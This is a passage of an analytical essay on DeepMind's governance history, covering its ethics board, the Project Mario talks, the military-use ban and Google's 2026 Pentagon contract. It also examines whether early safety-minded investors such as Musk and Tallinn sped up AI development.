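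Metz and colleagues write that the board never had a second meeting. This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's statement in January 2016, unless he was counting informal contacts or describing another group. His phrase "internal board" fits a group of Google and DeepMind employees better than one that included Musk, Hoffman and Ord. Hodson's sources were also still talking about the board in 2019 as if it existed. But nobody has described a meeting of a second group, so Hassabis was more likely giving a favorable description of a board that had met once and lost at least one outside member to a competitor.

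### Project Mario

DeepMind's founders next asked Google for a different legal structure, in talks they code-named Project Mario. Four days before the SpaceX meeting, Google had announced that it would reorganise under a new holding company, Alphabet, and turn some of its more speculative projects into separate companies. This gave the founders an opening to ask for more independence.

Under the plan, a board of nine would have governed DeepMind, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Five votes make a majority, so in a dispute between DeepMind and Alphabet, either side would have needed two of the three independents to win. The SpaceX meeting had brought together the same kinds of people but had no known rules for voting.

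The plan addressed the main weakness of the first board, which was that Alphabet could ignore people it disagreed with. But Alphabet owned all of DeepMind and paid all its bills, and the plan would have given it a third of the votes. In 2014 Google had agreed to a board whose control would begin only when AGI existed. The new board would have immediately governed a laboratory whose research Google wanted to use in its products. DeepMind had also become much more valuable. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, about ten years earlier than most researchers had expected.

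Hoffman pledged $1 billion to support the plan. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of £470 million in 2018, so at that rate the pledge would have lasted about a year and a half. Outside money also could not make DeepMind independent if Alphabet refused to sell. But it could help the founders leave and start again with any researchers who followed them, which made the threat of a walkout more believable.

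Metz and colleagues report that when the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised the salaries and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. The founders' best protection after the sale had been the possibility that DeepMind's people would leave together. Companies usually hand over share awards in instalments over several years, so employees lose money if they resign early. The founders and their staff both accepted larger awards, so they had more to lose by resigning and were less likely to leave together.

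Google was also under little pressure to finish the talks, because it already controlled DeepMind, which needed more money and computers each year. Suleyman, who had bargained hardest for the first board, went on leave in 2019 and then took a job at Google. By the time the talks ended, the founders had spent longer negotiating with Google than running an independent company. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the negotiations and that Hassabis had told the staff a month earlier.

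### Review from inside Google

DeepMind's separate management ended two years later, in April 2023, when Google merged the company with its own AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis ran the combined unit, so DeepMind's leadership gained staff and influence, but the unit's most important job was now to build Gemini for Google's products and customers.

Several other bodies had meanwhile taken on parts of the work the founders had planned for the ethics and safety board. In October 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) argued that technologists must take responsibility for the social effects of their work. The unit could study those effects but had no power to stop Google from releasing a product.

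DeepMind's health business, founded in February 2016, had a panel of outside reviewers from the start. In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) named all nine of its members, among them Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. DeepMind could therefore name its overseers and let them publish their findings when the subject was hospital software. But the panel's remit depended on a unit that Google was free to reorganise, and the panel ended after Google announced in November 2018 that it was absorbing the health business.

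DeepMind now relies on councils of its own employees. Its Responsibility and Safety Council checks projects against Google's AI Principles, and Legg leads an AGI Safety Council that deals with the extreme risks he was warning about in 2009. Employees can see unfinished work and ask for changes early, which would be hard for outsiders meeting once or twice a year. But they work for the company whose projects they review, and Google can rewrite the principles they apply.

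Google can also move the staff who do this work. In August 2026, it transferred its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics feared that the team would lose access to the researchers, along with some of its independence and ability to detect threats.

Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* examines the choices a company faces when it sets up such a board and how they affect the board's ability to reduce risk. Two of the most important choices are who sits on the board and whether its decisions bind the company.

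| Body | Members | Power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety board | Founders, Google executives, outsiders | Reportedly control of AGI | One known meeting, in 2015 |
| Health review panel | Nine named outsiders | Could publish criticism | Ended after Google absorbed the health business |
| Project Mario board | Three DeepMind, three Alphabet, three independent | Majority vote over DeepMind | Google ended the talks in 2021 |
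| Google's advisory council | Eight outsiders planned | Advice | Cancelled in 2019 |
| Internal councils | Employees | Review of projects | Still described by DeepMind in 2025 |

Google tolerated outsiders who could advise or criticise and internal reviewers with some authority over projects, but it never let a working body have both independent members and the power to overrule the company.

### The ban on military use

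The military ban was easier to test than the condition on control of AGI, because armed forces already wanted the technology. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders demanded in 2014 that nothing DeepMind made be used for any military purpose. Google's later public commitments covered more of the company but banned much less.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI Principles. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) says that the principles ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms, and that they led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year. But they let Google keep working with armed forces in other ways, such as cybersecurity and training.

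The same year, DeepMind and its three founders signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack human targets without a person making the decision. They promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons. Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed.

| Commitment | What it ruled out | Who could drop it | Position in 2026 |
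|---|---|---|---|
| Contract of 2014 | All military use of DeepMind's technology | Whoever signed it; the names are not public | Text never published, no known enforcement |
| AI Principles of 2018 | Weapons and some surveillance, for all of Google | Google | Google removed both bans in February 2025 |
| Pledge of 2018 | Support for lethal autonomous weapons | Each signatory | The signatories disagree in practice about what it requires |

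#### The staff letter and the change of principles

In May 2024 about 200 people at DeepMind, some 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. Perrigo reported the letter in Time that August. The signatories were worried about Project Nimbus, under which Google sells cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. They asked DeepMind's leaders to find out whether armed forces and weapons makers were using its technology, to end their access, and to set up a new governance body to prevent such customers from using it in future.

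Ten years after the sale, employees were asking for much the same protection that the founders thought they had obtained. The merger with Google Brain had made the question more pressing. In 2014, a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology affected one small laboratory, but once DeepMind was building Gemini, the same ban would have covered the main AI product that Google's cloud business sold. The staff, who could not read the contract, appealed to the company's mission and its AI Principles.

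Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Google would now weigh a project's likely benefits against its likely harms instead of keeping a list of forbidden uses. This allows for cases that nobody foresaw in 2018, but it also lets Google approve almost any project it has good enough reasons to want.

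#### The Pentagon contract

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their systems. The AI company Anthropic had a contract that ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and some kinds of surveillance. When it refused to remove those limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, tried to keep Google from accepting the terms. He and his colleagues collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean, and more than 600 employees later signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified AI work. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a seven-member review body. If Google overrode the body's advice, it would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI employees. Hassabis asked Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate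 the proposal, but Turner never received an assessment.

News that Google had signed came out on 27 April. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the US Department of War named Google one of eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the contract as having no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. According to Turner, whose description is more exact, the contract says what the military "should not" do with the system, but that wording is not binding.

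Several people resigned over Google's military work. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left in June over the new contracts. Turner's resignation became public in July. In October a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, left too. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids and stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal was announced, using sick leave and holiday. That month the BBC spoke to several people who had recently left DeepMind or were preparing to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). These resignations visibly hurt Google, but they came after it had signed.

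Internal review had some effect. Turner writes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, and he counts this in the company's favour. Reviewers can tell roughly what a customer wants to do from a bid to supply drones, but not from a contract for any lawful use, and the military need not tell Google later how it used Gemini on a classified network. Google's new principles require it to weigh benefits against harms, but for much of this work its reviewers won't know what the harms are.

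#### What happened to the original clause

Neither company has published the 2014 clause, and there is no known amendment to it or attempt to enforce it. If it still applied in the broad form that Metz and colleagues describe, supplying Gemini, which is DeepMind's technology, to the Pentagon would almost certainly break it. So the clause may have expired, or Google and DeepMind may have privately replaced it, perhaps when they merged the laboratories. It may also still be in force, with nobody both able and willing to enforce it.

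The last possibility would explain the silence as well as the other two do. Once Google owned DeepMind, only the founders could realistically enforce the clause, and Hassabis helped write the announcement that removed the weapons ban. Employees and the public had no part in the contract and have never seen it, so Google and the founders could have dropped the clause once both stopped wanting it.

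### Hassabis's case for trust

Hassabis and Suleyman each spent years on the governance talks, and both came to regard them as futile. That conclusion is comfortable for both of them because, if no structure could have worked, there is less reason to ask whether they should have put the terms in a public document or given an outsider the right to enforce them.

Hassabis now puts more faith in personal trust. In remarks that Turner quotes, he doubted that such a board would act well "when it came to the crunch". On this view, board members would face the same pressure as everyone else in a crisis and would know less than the people running the laboratory, so it is better for a careful person to take part in the decisions, with owners who know him and listen to him.

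Events at OpenAI give him some support. A non-profit board had full legal power over the company and used it in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom it no longer trusted. Investors and employees objected, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the formal authority that DeepMind's founders had wanted for their own board, but it still lost to people who could take their money and skills elsewhere.

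The military ban is a harder case for Hassabis because he ran DeepMind both when Google changed its principles and when it signed with the Pentagon. Turner argues that if Hassabis's involvement were as valuable as he says, the contract should show some sign of it. But the contract's limits are not binding, and Turner judges them weaker than those OpenAI obtained from the Pentagon. Turner acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Nobody outside the negotiations can rule that out, but without visible evidence of a benefit, employees and the public have very little to rely on.

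Hassabis may have changed his mind about military work rather than lost an argument over it, as his public reasons suggest. He says that Google has to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. People who want democracies to be well defended can reasonably hold this view, and some of them would say that the 2014 ban was a mistake. But it differs from the position he took when he sold the company. Anyone who relied on his judgement in 2014 to keep DeepMind's work away from armed forces would have been disappointed, however sincere he was on both occasions.

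A written commitment is meant to hold even when people change their minds in this way, or at least to make them admit that they have. Turner quotes Hassabis as telling staff that "nothing's changed about our principles". Google had published the old principles, so Turner could compare them with the new ones and show that the bans were gone. Nobody outside the two companies can make the same comparison with the 2014 contract.

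Still, the ban's history does not prove that contracts work where trust fails. DeepMind had both a signed contract and a founder in charge, and neither kept Gemini out of the Pentagon. Anthropic, by contrast, held to its limits under heavy pressure. Those limits were in its contract with the Pentagon, so the military needed Anthropic's consent to remove them. Anthropic's leaders were willing to refuse, and they had no parent company to overrule them. DeepMind's ban was a promise from its owner, which wanted to sell Gemini to the Pentagon.

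Hassabis thought DeepMind's safety should rest on people rather than boards, but that trust also depends on particular people staying in their jobs. He sold DeepMind to a Google run by Page, but Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in 2019, and Pichai refused to give DeepMind its independence. In August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced a change of leadership at DeepMind. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and handed DeepMind's daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai. Hassabis said he wanted time to focus on the big picture as AGI came close. He can still advise the laboratory, but he no longer runs it.

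Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) lists an internal fight over defence contracts among the troubles surrounding the change, along with delayed models and the loss of senior staff. Dean left at the same time to start a company. Turner welcomed his departure as consistent with his pledge against autonomous weapons, though he noted that no public information connects it to the Pentagon deal. The departure also exposes a weakness in Turner's proposal, which relied on Google's chief scientist to appoint the review body, a job he had hoped Dean would do. If Google had adopted the plan in March, the body would have lost its sponsor within five months, although its published rules might have made it harder to abolish quietly.

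Hassabis still supports some formal oversight. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* describes his July 2026 proposal to create a standards body within the US government for companies that build the most advanced AI. He modelled it on FINRA, the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. An outside regulator would avoid the problem that ruined his earlier plans, because Google could not cancel or reorganise it. It would help much less with the military ban, because the US government was itself the customer that demanded unrestricted use of Gemini.

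## Whether the investment reduced or added to the danger

Musk and Tallinn owned too little of DeepMind to make it safer through their shares, and they invested too little to speed AI up much. Musk had a larger effect by drawing Google's attention to DeepMind and by backing OpenAI in 2015. OpenAI helped end DeepMind's hope of getting far enough ahead of everyone else to slow down. How far Musk's shareholding contributed to any of this depends on what would have happened if someone else had bought the shares, or nobody had.

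### A model of displacement

Suppose an investor puts x dollars into a funding round, and let q be the chance that someone else would have supplied the money. On average, the investor displaces qx dollars and adds (1 − q)x dollars that the company would not otherwise have had. The table shows these amounts for the $5 million that Musk reportedly invested, which bought 3.1% of DeepMind.

| Chance that someone else would have paid (q) | Displaced money | New money | Part of DeepMind kept from others |
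|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $4.95 million | $0.05 million | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | $4.5 million | $0.5 million | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | $1.5 million | $3.5 million | 0.9% |

If other investors would have supplied only 30% of Musk's money without him, he was mostly giving an AGI company extra money. Even if they would have supplied 90%, DeepMind got half a million dollars more than it otherwise would have. An investor who wants to displace others without speeding the company up needs that share to be very close to 100%.

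Whether the investment did more good than harm depends on q, the chance that a dollar invested displaced someone else's; b, the good done by displacing a dollar; and h, the harm done by a new dollar. It did more good than harm if qb is greater than (1 − q)h, which is the case when q is greater than h/(h + b). If b and h are equal, q only has to be above one half. But 3% of the shares carried almost no power, so keeping them from an indifferent investor did little good. If h were ten times b, q would have to be above about 0.91, and a 90% chance of displacement would not be quite enough.

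The model leaves out the voice in the company that an investor can gain at any value of q, and the founders' time. An investor who pays promptly saves the founders weeks of meetings with other investors, and they can use that time for research. So even an investor whose money only replaces what others would have invested may speed the company up a little.

The sums were small compared with DeepMind's later spending. If DeepMind had spent $50 million evenly over the 35 months between its series A and the sale, $3.5 million would have covered about two and a half months and $500,000 about 11 days. In 2015, when Google was funding it, DeepMind lost $3.5 million roughly every two weeks. Sums this small could have brought powerful AI noticeably closer only if DeepMind would have collapsed or changed course without them.

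### How scarce DeepMind's money was

In a conversation at Stanford, Hassabis recalled that venture capitalists who heard his plan in 2010 were "quite confused" (McDowell 2026). This suggests that other investors probably wouldn't have replaced the money from Thiel, who supplied most of the series A. Without him DeepMind might have started later and smaller, or not at all. But Thiel wanted AGI sooner, so he had no reason to mind if his money made that difference.

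Money was easier to find by the time Tallinn's fund invested. The fund bought about 164,000 shares over two rounds, while Founders Fund seems to have bought about 1.6 million after the series A. A shareholder buying ten times as many shares could probably have bought Tallinn's series B shares too, so a q of about 0.9 is plausible for those. It was probably lower for his series C shares, because Founders Fund was pulling back by then.

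How much of Musk's $5 million DeepMind would not otherwise have raised depends on exactly when he bought his shares. If he bought before Founders Fund gave up leading the series C, Chau might well have bought those shares instead. If he bought afterwards, nearly all of the $5 million would have been new money, because the round fell far short of its target.

The reported sums don't settle which it was. Chau's $13.6 million and Founders Fund's $9.2 million make up $22.8 million of a round that closed at just over $25 million. The remainder is only about half of what Musk is said to have invested. He may have bought shares separately, before the round ran into trouble, or one of the figures may be wrong. Anything from 0.3 to 0.9 fits what is known.

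Hassabis has recalled being fed up with scrambling around for money. According to Millicosm, he was spending half his time in California looking for investors, and he hated it. This is good evidence that raising money was hard, but weaker evidence that he would have failed to raise it. A founder can find fundraising exhausting and still fill the round. Hassabis also had a reason to remember the search as hopeless, because that explains why he gave up the independence he had promised his staff. The shortfall in the Series C is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how he felt.

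If Musk had not invested his $5 million, the most likely alternative in late 2013 was a technology company that wanted to own DeepMind outright, and Google and Facebook were both interested. With less cash, the founders would probably have sold a little sooner and bargained from a weaker position. Some of Musk's money may therefore have delayed the sale he later tried to stop and given the founders time to hold out for their conditions. This counts in favour of the investment, although the conditions eventually achieved little.

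### What the displaced shares bought

If Founders Fund had bought Tallinn's shares and Musk's as well as its own, it would have held about 31.5% of DeepMind instead of 27.4%. Either stake was large enough to block a change to the company's articles but too small to control the company. The same founders would have negotiated with Google, and there is no reason to think they would have got a different result.

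DeepMind might have been more likely to stay independent if someone quieter had owned Musk's 3%, since Musk's talk about the company helped bring Page to Hassabis. But an investor who cared only about profit might not have kept quiet either, and one who wanted a quick sale might have called Google on purpose.

Tallinn had more access than a 1% stake would normally give him, because he also sat on the board. But he had that access because the company was willing to give it to him, and he might have had much of it as an unpaid adviser, without his fund investing. In April 2026 he said on Manifold that he didn't think he could make the companies he had invested in do something they didn't want to do.

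### What famous names added

A well-known investor can bring in other people's money, which works against displacement. Suppose Musk's name had attracted $2 million from investors who would not otherwise have invested. At a q of 0.9, the additional money DeepMind raised because of him would rise from $500,000 to $2.5 million. An investor can limit how much he invests much more easily than how much his reputation attracts from others.

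Suleyman certainly thought the names were useful, because he used them to make DeepMind look stronger to Google. There is less evidence that they attracted other investors. Thiel was on the shareholder list before Tallinn or Musk, and the two largest known investors in the series C had their own reasons to buy. Founders Fund was protecting an existing relationship, and Chau had got to know Hassabis herself.

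Tallinn's reputation may have helped more with hiring. He argued on Manifold that AI leaders who admit the technology could cause extinction have more legitimacy with their staff, because clever engineers can see the danger for themselves. He thought Mark Zuckerberg's need to pay billions for researchers was some evidence that dismissing the risk costs a company money. If he is right, having a director known for worrying about AI would have made DeepMind more attractive to careful people. Those people were also good at building AI, so hiring them would have made DeepMind both safer and faster.

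Tallinn has said that being able to point to safety-minded investors may have helped Anthropic recruit at first, though he wasn't sure. No early DeepMind employee is known to have said that Tallinn's or Musk's name persuaded them to join. Legg's own warnings, which went back to his 2008 thesis, would have reassured a worried recruit at least as well as the investors' names.

People can also take an investor's involvement as approval of the company. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly for this reason. He also feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. At DeepMind, Tallinn's involvement was more likely than Musk's to be taken as approval, because Tallinn sat on the company's board and was one of the largest donors to Yudkowsky's institute. A researcher who trusted the people around the institute could have taken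 his involvement as a sign that DeepMind's plan was safe enough.

### The plan to build a lead and spend it

Tallinn said on Manifold that Hassabis had "for a while" followed a strategy in which DeepMind would build a comfortable lead over everyone else in AI. At some point it would stop making its systems more capable and "spend down the lead" on making the situation safer.

Suppose DeepMind is three years ahead of its nearest rival as it approaches AGI and needs two years to work out how to control the system. It can pause for two years and still be a year ahead. If its lead is only four months, a rival that keeps working catches up four months into the pause and has the most advanced system for the other 20 months.

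Under this plan, money that made DeepMind faster than its rivals was useful, because early speed would make a delay possible later, when it would do the most good. This conflicts with Tallinn's rule of keeping his stake small to avoid acceleration. An investor who believed in the plan should have wanted to give DeepMind as much new money as possible, while one who expected it to fail should have worried about any new money. Tallinn's small stake makes more sense if he doubted the plan or learned of it only later. He did not say when Hassabis adopted it.

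According to Mallaby, Hassabis imagined gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded research centre to concentrate on building a safe superintelligence. People compared the idea to the Manhattan Project. The plan required the best researchers to work together, and it required DeepMind's owner to let the company stop just as its work became most valuable. After the sale, Hassabis would have needed Google's consent to use DeepMind's lead in this way.

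Tallinn says the strategy stopped working once OpenAI was founded, followed by Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Researchers move between these companies and take their ideas with them, so none gets very far ahead. If one company slows down alone, it drops out of the race and the others carry on.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made slowing down even harder. Mallaby writes that OpenAI rushed the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. He thinks ChatGPT's success destroyed companies' incentives to release their models gradually. Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". A company with a three-year lead would not have had to react to a competitor's chatbot.

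The plan might have failed even if OpenAI had never been founded. Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already competing for the same researchers, and DeepMind gave away part of its lead by publishing its methods. But those companies mostly wanted AI for their products, while OpenAI's founders set out to build AGI before Google did.

### How OpenAI began

Mallaby presents the founding of OpenAI as a betrayal. He writes that Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans at the safety board's August 2015 meeting and then "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis. Hassabis saw it this way, and the timing seems to support him, since OpenAI launched less than four months after the meeting.

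Emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, show that the idea is older. At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in young start-ups. The emails in the table are from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

| Date in 2015 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 May | Altman suggests that YC start "a Manhattan Project for AI"; Musk replies that it is probably worth a conversation |
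| 24 June | Altman proposes a mission, a first team of 7 to 10 people and five overseers, including himself and Musk; Musk replies, "Agree on all" |
| 14 August | DeepMind's safety board meets at SpaceX |
| 20 November | Altman sends Musk a plan for a non-profit with both of them on its board |
| 22 November | Musk asks for the announcement to give a $1 billion commitment instead of $100 million |
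| 11 December | OpenAI launches |

Musk had agreed to Altman's outline 51 days before the meeting, so he can't have got the idea for OpenAI from what DeepMind said there. But the emails make his conduct look worse in another way, because he had already agreed to help start a competitor when he hosted the people overseeing DeepMind. The emails don't show whether he told them.

The meeting may still have affected how much he was willing to do. He left it with a low opinion of Google's executives, and by November he was promising to cover whatever part of the $1 billion other donors did not provide. He explained in his email that a smaller figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Their spending was public knowledge, so he did not need DeepMind's plans to know about it.

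These emails became public through a lawsuit and OpenAI's own blog posts, so both sides had reasons to favor some messages over others. A jury rejected Musk's case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Even if other messages are missing, the May and June exchanges would be hard to misread. Altman made the proposal, and he wrote in the first email that he thought stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

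OpenAI's founders also disagreed with Hassabis about how to make AI safe. He wanted one careful team far ahead of the others. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Musk in March 2016 that many AI systems of about the same ability could keep one bad actor in check. Two months earlier, someone whose name is blacked out had warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that OpenAI would share less of its science as it came closer to building AI. Musk agreed, but OpenAI's founders never accepted that DeepMind should have the lead.

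In February 2016, Musk told Brockman to offer recruits more money, writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its chance of creating a true artificial mind was likely to pass 10% within two or three years, and he objected to what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The competition over pay had begun on the day OpenAI launched, when Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his whole team. Altman proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

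### What the shareholding can explain

Musk's friendship with Hassabis did more to produce OpenAI than his DeepMind shares did. Hassabis had alarmed him about AI before he bought any shares, and Musk would probably have stayed alarmed even if he had never invested. Altman had his own reason to want a rival to Google. The shares mattered mainly because Musk boasted about them to Page. If that led Google to pursue DeepMind sooner, it strengthened Google, which Altman and Musk later wanted to beat.

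Even this connection is uncertain. Google had bought Hinton's group in 2013 and had strong AI researchers of its own, so Altman might have wanted to beat it to AGI even if it had not bought DeepMind. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that Musk gave the same motive in July 2026, saying that he backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI and that this unintentionally sped up the race. He was talking about his support for OpenAI, a much larger commitment than his $5 million of DeepMind shares.

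Tallinn's investment has no known connection to OpenAI's founding. Neither man funded DeepMind's start, since neither took part in the series A. All that can be said with confidence is that together they added at most a few million dollars to a company short of cash, and that one of them talked about DeepMind to the man who bought it.

### The charge of acceleration

Some critics say that people who feared AI have repeatedly helped speed up its development. A 2025 online essay makes this argument about the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and calls them "moderate accelerationists". Several of them had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, early versions of the language model behind ChatGPT. The essay says that over three years, the amount of data grew 100 times, the number of adjustable values inside the model 1,000 times, and the amount of computing 10,000 times. Its author guesses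 that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

The essay treats DeepMind as the first case in a repeating pattern. The founders of an AGI company talk about safety, which attracts worried engineers and early money. The company then becomes dependent on a large technology firm for cash and computers. Its safety-minded supporters lose faith in its leaders and back a new company that promises to do better. OpenAI follows DeepMind in this pattern, and Anthropic follows OpenAI.

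The emails support the link between DeepMind and OpenAI, since they show that Musk's fear of DeepMind drove him to recruit harder. But the essay's evidence of acceleration concerns language models, which DeepMind came to late. Around 2019 it underestimated how much researchers could gain just by making the models larger, and it fell behind for a while. So DeepMind probably sped up today's AI more by frightening other people into competing with it than through its own inventions.

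DeepMind's funding also doesn't fit the pattern well. Thiel, the main early backer, was impatient for AGI, and the investors who were worried about AGI supplied only about 13% of the money. Critics have a stronger case against Yudkowsky, who introduced DeepMind to Thiel when the company had almost no other way to raise money. The introduction cost Yudkowsky nothing, but it probably did more to speed up AGI than Tallinn's and Musk's investments combined, judging by how much new money each brought in.

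### The replies

The most common reply is that other investors would have provided the money anyway. Tallinn has made this argument about Anthropic, saying that critics are wrong to suggest AI would have developed much more slowly without him, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. The argument is strong for 2021, when venture firms were eager to back people leaving OpenAI. It is weaker for DeepMind, whose founders were not yet prominent and whose last round raised less than half its target. It probably applies to Tallinn's series B shares, but may not apply to some of Musk's money.

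But the wider field did not depend on DeepMind, as the bidding for Hinton's group had shown. If DeepMind had run out of money in 2013, most of its researchers would have found work at Google or Facebook within months. Some might have worked on products instead of AGI, which would have slowed progress a little, but they would have had more computers.

Others doubt that acceleration was harmful. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, has argued that if AI had developed more slowly, hardware would have kept improving in the meantime. Someone could then have made the software suddenly more powerful by running it on far more machines, leaving society less time to adapt. The 2025 essay objects that AI companies create demand for chips, so developing AI sooner also makes hardware improve faster.

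If DeepMind brought all AI progress forward by a year, safety researchers would lose the last year before AGI. Many more people would be working on safety in that year than in 2013, when almost nobody was, so losing it would matter more. The loss would be smaller if the safety field grows mainly because new AI systems alarm people, since earlier systems would also have brought researchers into the field earlier.

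Another defence of the investment is that somebody less concerned with safety might otherwise have led the field. One reader of the 2025 essay argued that when people who worry about AI refuse to build it, they do more to leave the work to those who don't worry than to delay it. In 2013 the alternatives to DeepMind included Facebook, which would not accept a safety board. Legg now leads a council on extreme risks inside one of the largest AI companies, a position he might not have had if DeepMind had failed.

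This defence is hard to combine with the claim that the money would have come anyway. If other investors would have replaced Musk and Tallinn, they did no harm, but they can't take credit for keeping DeepMind in the lead. If their money did keep DeepMind in the lead, it also sped the company up. Critics likewise can't claim that the investment was both irrelevant and a serious cause of the race.

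The argument about careful founders is therefore a better reason for starting DeepMind than for buying its shares in 2012 or 2013, when those founders were already running it.

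## How the investors later judged the bet

Tallinn said in 2023 that his plan to make AI safer by investing in AI companies had failed, but he is not known to have said whether buying DeepMind shares was a mistake. Musk has warned about DeepMind and its owner for more than a decade, and since 2023 he has also had his own rival company. Thiel and Founders Fund have said little about the sale, so their later actions are better evidence of their view.

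| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Musk | Comment on a website | DeepMind's speed |
| February 2016 | Musk | Emails about pay at OpenAI | DeepMind as a competitor |
| July 2020 | Musk | Newspaper interview | DeepMind's game-playing programs |
| April 2023 | Tallinn | AI companies' refusal to back a pause | His whole investment strategy |
| June 2025 | Thiel | Newspaper interview | AI in general |
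| April 2026 | Tallinn | Podcast | AI companies, safety work and Hassabis |
| April 2026 | Musk | Trial of his suit against OpenAI | Page and Google |
| December 2026 | Tallinn | BBC interview | All training of new AI |

### Tallinn and "Plan A"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Musk signed it, but Anthropic and other laboratories that Tallinn had funded did not. A month later Tallinn told Semafor, "Plan A failed." He complained of a "dissonance" between worrying in private and publicly avoiding any step that would address the worry.

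Plan A was Tallinn's whole strategy of investing in AI companies to steer them. DeepMind was a small part of that strategy and a poor test of it, because by 2023 he had held no shares in the company and no seat on its board for nine years. Its conduct that year could show at most that his influence had not lasted.

Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter was better evidence of how worried its leaders were than a refusal to stop training alone would have been. A company that stops by itself falls behind, but the letter called for every laboratory to stop together and committed nobody to stop first, so Anthropic had little to lose by signing. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, offered the more innocent explanation that the company never signs petitions. Tallinn credited Anthropic with holding back its chatbot, Claude, while it dealt with safety concerns, but he doubted that anyone should be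 building such systems.

Three years later, he said on Manifold that the organisers had chosen a six-month limit partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without governments. So they can't have had much hope that the companies would stop voluntarily. His disappointment makes more sense if he at least expected worried executives to say publicly that they wanted a pause.

In May 2023 Hassabis, Legg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They were now voicing their worry publicly, but the statement contained no specific proposals.

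Tallinn kept investing. On Manifold in May 2024, he explained his rule about voice and displacement in the present tense. He said that a full-time team now handled most of his investments, but that he still tried to take any opportunity he thought would make things safer. So in 2023 he probably meant that he no longer expected such investments to be enough; he can't have meant that they were worthless. He had told Semafor that governments should cap the computing power used to train new models, and by 2024 he was moving from supporting safety research towards more direct action, such as promoting legislation.

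### Tallinn in 2026

In late April 2026 Tallinn returned to Manifold and said he couldn't make any of the companies do something it didn't want to do. Anthropic had recently delayed the release of a powerful model called Mythos, and the host asked whether Tallinn had played a part. "Not directly," he answered. He had reason to claim some credit, because he thought the delay was the first serious counterexample to the view that AI companies will not regulate themselves. His answer is therefore good evidence that he had little influence, even at a company whose first funding round he had led.

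Later in the recording, someone asked him how to make spending on AI safety more effective. He replied that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that people can be much more certain of having an effect than of whether it is good. He was talking about safety work, especially technical research, not DeepMind. Much of that research has also helped companies make AI more capable, which is why he had called it a "double-edged sword" in 2024.

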